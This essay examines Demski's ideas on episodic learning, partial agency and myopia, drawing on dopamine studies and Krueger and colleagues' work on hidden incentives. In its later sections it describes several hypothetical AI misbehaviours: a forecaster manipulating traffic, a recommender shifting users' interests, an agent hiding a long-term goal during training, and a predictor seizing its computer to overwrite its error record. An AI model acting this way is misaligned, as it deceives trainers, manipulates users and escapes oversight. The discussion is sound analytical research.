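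Demski is right that a lifetime is not an episode. Natural selection needs no cutoff because it doesn't involve adding up a score. The type that leaves more descendants becomes more common, whichever generation the benefit appears in.

Demski also regards evolution as an exception to his view that learning to act depends on learning to predict. Evolution selects genomes directly by their actual reproductive success. He compares a population, which tries many genomes at once, to an agent that could take several actions at each step and get feedback on all of them. An ordinary agent would need a model or a simulator to get that feedback.

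Evolution still needs repeated trials. A gene has many carriers, so good and bad luck average out, much as they did for the lamp in the REINFORCE example. Sexual reproduction also combines the gene with different sets of other genes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. Conditions have to stay similar long enough for these comparisons to be useful.

Demski says that evolution "seems myopic" but doesn't specify in what sense. Evolution has difficulty selecting for traits whose benefits are delayed or shared. If a trait lowers reproduction by 1% per generation and brings a benefit only after 500 generations, the ratio of carriers to rivals will by then have shrunk to 0.7% of its initial value. If one type of grazing animal spares the grass and everyone's young eat better, the sparing type gains no advantage over its rivals unless its neighbours are mostly relatives.

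Markets don't start over each year either, since firms carry over their debts, customers and reputations. Competition can remove a badly run firm without anyone working out which decision ruined it. But to improve before it fails, a firm has to work out which decisions are hurting it, just as an animal has to learn before it dies. Demski concludes that evolved agents might still need a separate predictor to learn within their lifetimes, and says similar comments apply to firms.

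Markets are a weaker example of learning without prediction, because the people in them predict constantly. Investors may fund a firm for years before it makes a profit, so its share price works somewhat like a critic's value estimate. Contracts can also create episodes within a market. A manager whose bonus depends only on this year's profit can gain by cancelling research that would have raised next year's profit.

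### Dopamine and the time between trials

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals the temporal-difference (TD) error. An animal's dopamine cells at first respond to a reward. Once the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the cells respond to the cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward does not arrive. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, Starkweather and Uchida describe the match between TD errors and the 1990s recordings of dopamine cells as exceptional.

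TD learning doesn't need episodes, but experimenters usually present cues and rewards in trials. Some simple models give the time between trials a value of zero, which adds an episode boundary that the animal may not recognise.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals instead look back from a reward to its likely cause. Because rewards are rarer than cues, this could take less effort than predicting what will follow every cue. Their algorithm, ANCCR, checks whether a cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a prediction. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and receives 50 rewards, 40 of them preceded by a tone. The backward association is 40/50, or 80%. Multiplying it by 50/100, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives a 40% chance that a tone leads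 to a reward.

Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in eleven tests, measuring dopamine release in mice. In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. According to the TD theory, the dopamine response to each drop should have fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar there, but it rose. In another test, the researchers increased the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon learned to lick later. Discounting should have weakened their dopamine response to the cue, but the response did not change significantly.

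A third test removed the division into trials. Cues came at random times, so a second cue sometimes sounded before the first cue's reward had arrived. A TD model that starts a new trial at every cue predicts a negative dopamine response to the second cue, because the predicted reward is now further away. The mice's response to the second cue was weaker than usual but still positive, as ANCCR predicted.

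Defenders of the TD account attribute such failures to how a model represents the task, not to the learning rule. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught 30 mice that odour A was followed by water 75% of the time. Some mice then received extra water without warning, while others received the same amount after a new odour, C. In both groups, odour A now preceded only half of the rewards, so a simple backward association would weaken equally.

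The mice licked less after odour A when the extra water came without warning, but not when odour C announced it. The dopamine response to odour A also fell much further without the warning. TD models could explain this if they gave a suitable value to the time between trials. When water may arrive at any moment, waiting is valuable, so odour A is only a small improvement. When odour C always comes first, the mouse can expect no extra water until it smells odour C. But a model that kept perfect track of the time since the last trial wrongly predicted a similar fall in both groups.

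The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) takes these results as support for the TD account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) calls that conclusion premature. It suggests that mice may partly treat odours A and C as the same cue because both precede water. Every reward would still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would preserve the association with odour A. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* also found that a model of causal learning fitted its dopamine recordings better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did. The dispute remains open, but in the successful models on both sides, the time between trials affects learning.

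### Longer waits and faster learning

If an animal updated its estimates by a fixed fraction after each trial, the number of trials would determine how much it learned. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirsty mice that heard a quarter-second tone shortly before receiving sugar water. Different groups waited different lengths of time between trials. Burke and colleagues counted the trials until a mouse began to lick in anticipation after the tone. The last column is that number multiplied by the wait.

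| Wait between trials | Trials per day | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of up to ten minutes between trials, mice learned in about the same total time however many trials they had, and removing nine out of ten trials made no measurable difference. With hour-long waits, they learned in very few trials, but not in the 1.3 that this pattern predicted. The dopamine response to the tone followed a similar pattern but appeared before the licking, after 36 trials with one-minute waits and 3.6 with ten-minute waits.

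Several control groups ruled out simpler explanations for the fast learning. Mice with one-minute waits and only six trials a day still learned slowly, so fresher attention or more nights of sleep per trial could not account for it. Spending an extra 55 minutes in the apparatus after the last trial didn't help much either. Playing other tones during the ten-minute waits did not slow learning.

The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When tones came one minute apart and only half led to sugar water, the mice that learned needed 45 rewards instead of 94. When only a tenth did, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four that mice with ten-minute waits needed.

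ANCCR predicts this pattern because it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. If an animal bases its estimates on roughly the last hour and received 60 rewards in that time, each should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate. If it received only six, each should count for about a sixth. The TD model that Burke and colleagues tested needed more total time to learn as the waits grew longer. Scaling its learning rate by the time between rewards improved the fit, though they consider this an arbitrary addition. A better representation of the waits might also improve the TD model's fit. ANCCR and this comparison come from overlapping research groups.

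In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation, that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when a reward will come. Burke and colleagues argue that such theories cannot explain the results from the half-rewarded group. Halving the rewards doubles both the trial time and the waiting time per reward, so those theories predict no change in the number of rewards needed for learning.

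These findings fit Demski's claim that animals don't learn in separate episodes. They are weaker evidence on whether an animal needs a model to assign credit to its actions, because the mice received sugar water whatever they did and only had to learn which cue mattered. If correct, ANCCR would support Demski's view that credit assignment uses a model, since it builds a map of which events cause which. The TD account would support model-free learning, provided the animal can work out from memory where it is in the task. Qian and colleagues found that recurrent neural networks trained by TD learning developed suitable representations without anyone designing them.

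### Partial agency and myopia

Episodes can distort a robot's aims as well as its estimates. A robot that gets credit for one evening at a time has no incentive to leave the door clear for the next evening. In *Partial Agency*, written before *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls an agent partial if it ignores some of the ways it could get what it wants. A full agent would use them all. An agent is myopic if it neglects the later effects of its actions.

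Suppose a network forecasts traffic every morning and drivers read the forecast. A slightly wrong forecast today could send everyone down one road and make tomorrow's traffic easier to predict. Ordinary training scores each forecast separately, so it weakens whatever in the network caused today's error. Tomorrow's better score strengthens whatever produces tomorrow's forecast, which need not be the same part. Demski compares parts to parasites if they benefit from the error without being weakened for it. The manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to cause today's error and produce tomorrow's forecast, but he expects this to be fragile.

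This kind of myopia is useful because people want accurate traffic forecasts without the forecaster manipulating traffic to make them come true. Reinforcement learning that credits actions with later rewards would encourage this manipulation.

Demski suspects that partial agency is common because "learning is basically episodic". To learn, an agent has to do much the same thing repeatedly and get feedback. Even without formal episodes, he argues, ergodicity and discounting create soft boundaries.

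The comparison works better for discounting than for ergodicity. Even in an ergodic environment, average-reward methods count the harm from a blocked door in full, so they can reward the robot for leaving the door clear.

### When an outer loop rewards later effects

A learner with a short horizon can still become less myopic if something else in its training selects for long-term results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies incentives for a learner to change the situations it will face later. In the paper, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and experience. Leaving the door clear would improve the robot's long-run performance, but this incentive is hidden when each episode lasts one evening.

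In one test, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The agent cannot observe that action, but its reward depends on it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by ½ but adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so each action was credited only with its immediate reward. As they intended, plain REINFORCE nearly always learned to defect.

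They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and varies settings such as the learning rate. An agent that cooperates with probability c averages a reward of (c − 1)/2 per step, so more cooperative agents tend to score better and get copied. REINFORCE still pushed every learner towards defection, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

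Part of the explanation is that the outer loop can select for results over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues used another REINFORCE learner as the outer loop, and had it maximise total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. They suggest that population-based training also exploits the correlation between an agent's current and past behaviour: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from that.

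The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so its estimates mostly reflect the −½ it earns for defecting after defecting and the 0 it earns for cooperating after cooperating. This can make the two actions look about equally good. Setting the discount factor to zero only limits which rewards count, whereas real episodes would also give each action a comparable starting point.

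Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step to hide the incentive again. The benefit of cooperating now went to the next learner to arrive, just as an animal that spares the grass benefits its rivals. Cooperation fell almost to its original level, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and short intervals.

Moving the learners didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and changed how often different types of user returned. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among recommenders with equal accuracy, it caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy. The simulation was designed to allow such changes, so it shows that an outer loop can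 amplify them but doesn't measure how large they are on real websites.

People can act as an outer loop too. A company might train a code editor on the immediate response to each suggestion but keep whichever version retains the most customers after a month. This would select for long-term effects on programmers, even though the reward for each suggestion excludes those effects.

### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

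Krueger and colleagues point out that even if the incentive to affect the future is hidden from an agent, the agent can still affect it by accident, as when the robot blocks tomorrow's door to save time tonight.

A trained network might also pursue goals that extend beyond the episode. Demski notes that such a network could behave myopically during training while having less myopic values. Suppose one robot wants high reward tonight and another wants a tidy flat for years. If careful work earned the most reward every evening, both would behave identically, and episodic training could not favour either. If sweeping everything into the corridor earned more, training would penalise the second robot's careful work. But the second robot might keep its goal if it swept everything into the corridor during training in order to pursue that goal later.

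Evolution selected animals for passing on genes, but animals pursue simpler things such as food and avoiding pain. Humans also plan centuries ahead, although none of their ancestors reproduced more because of results that had not yet happened. A myopic selection process can therefore produce agents that look far ahead.

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai raised the possibility that a trained predictor might come to value a low recorded error for its own sake, then take over the computer and overwrite the record. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because the network would need a detailed model of the computer to have such a goal, and training would probably produce a simpler goal first. Neither offered experimental evidence.

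### Does any learning scheme reward full agency?

Demski conjectures in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that no learning scheme gives an agent an incentive for full agency. He reasons that learning to act always requires predictions, either learned or built in, and that relying on models always produces some form of myopia.

He presents evolution as a counterexample to the view behind the first premise, and later accepted REINFORCE with decaying credit as another plausible counterexample. The second premise is less clear, because his examples include an agent that fails to account for others predicting its choices, and that failure is not about time. None of the experiments here test that kind of partial agency.

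The evidence supports the narrower claim that training does not directly reward an action's effects beyond an episode when it credits the action only with rewards inside that episode and nothing else selects for later results. Average-reward learning shows that a training method doesn't need episode boundaries, and population-based training shows that one learner's boundary may not apply to the whole system. Neither result refutes the full conjecture, because counting all future rewards is only one part of full agency.

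In *Partial Agency*, Demski said he was not conjecturing that all learning algorithms produce partial agents, and suggested that steadily weaker discounting might approach full agency. He later made a similar conjecture in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, but called the argument for it "pretty out there" and said he didn't believe it with high probability.
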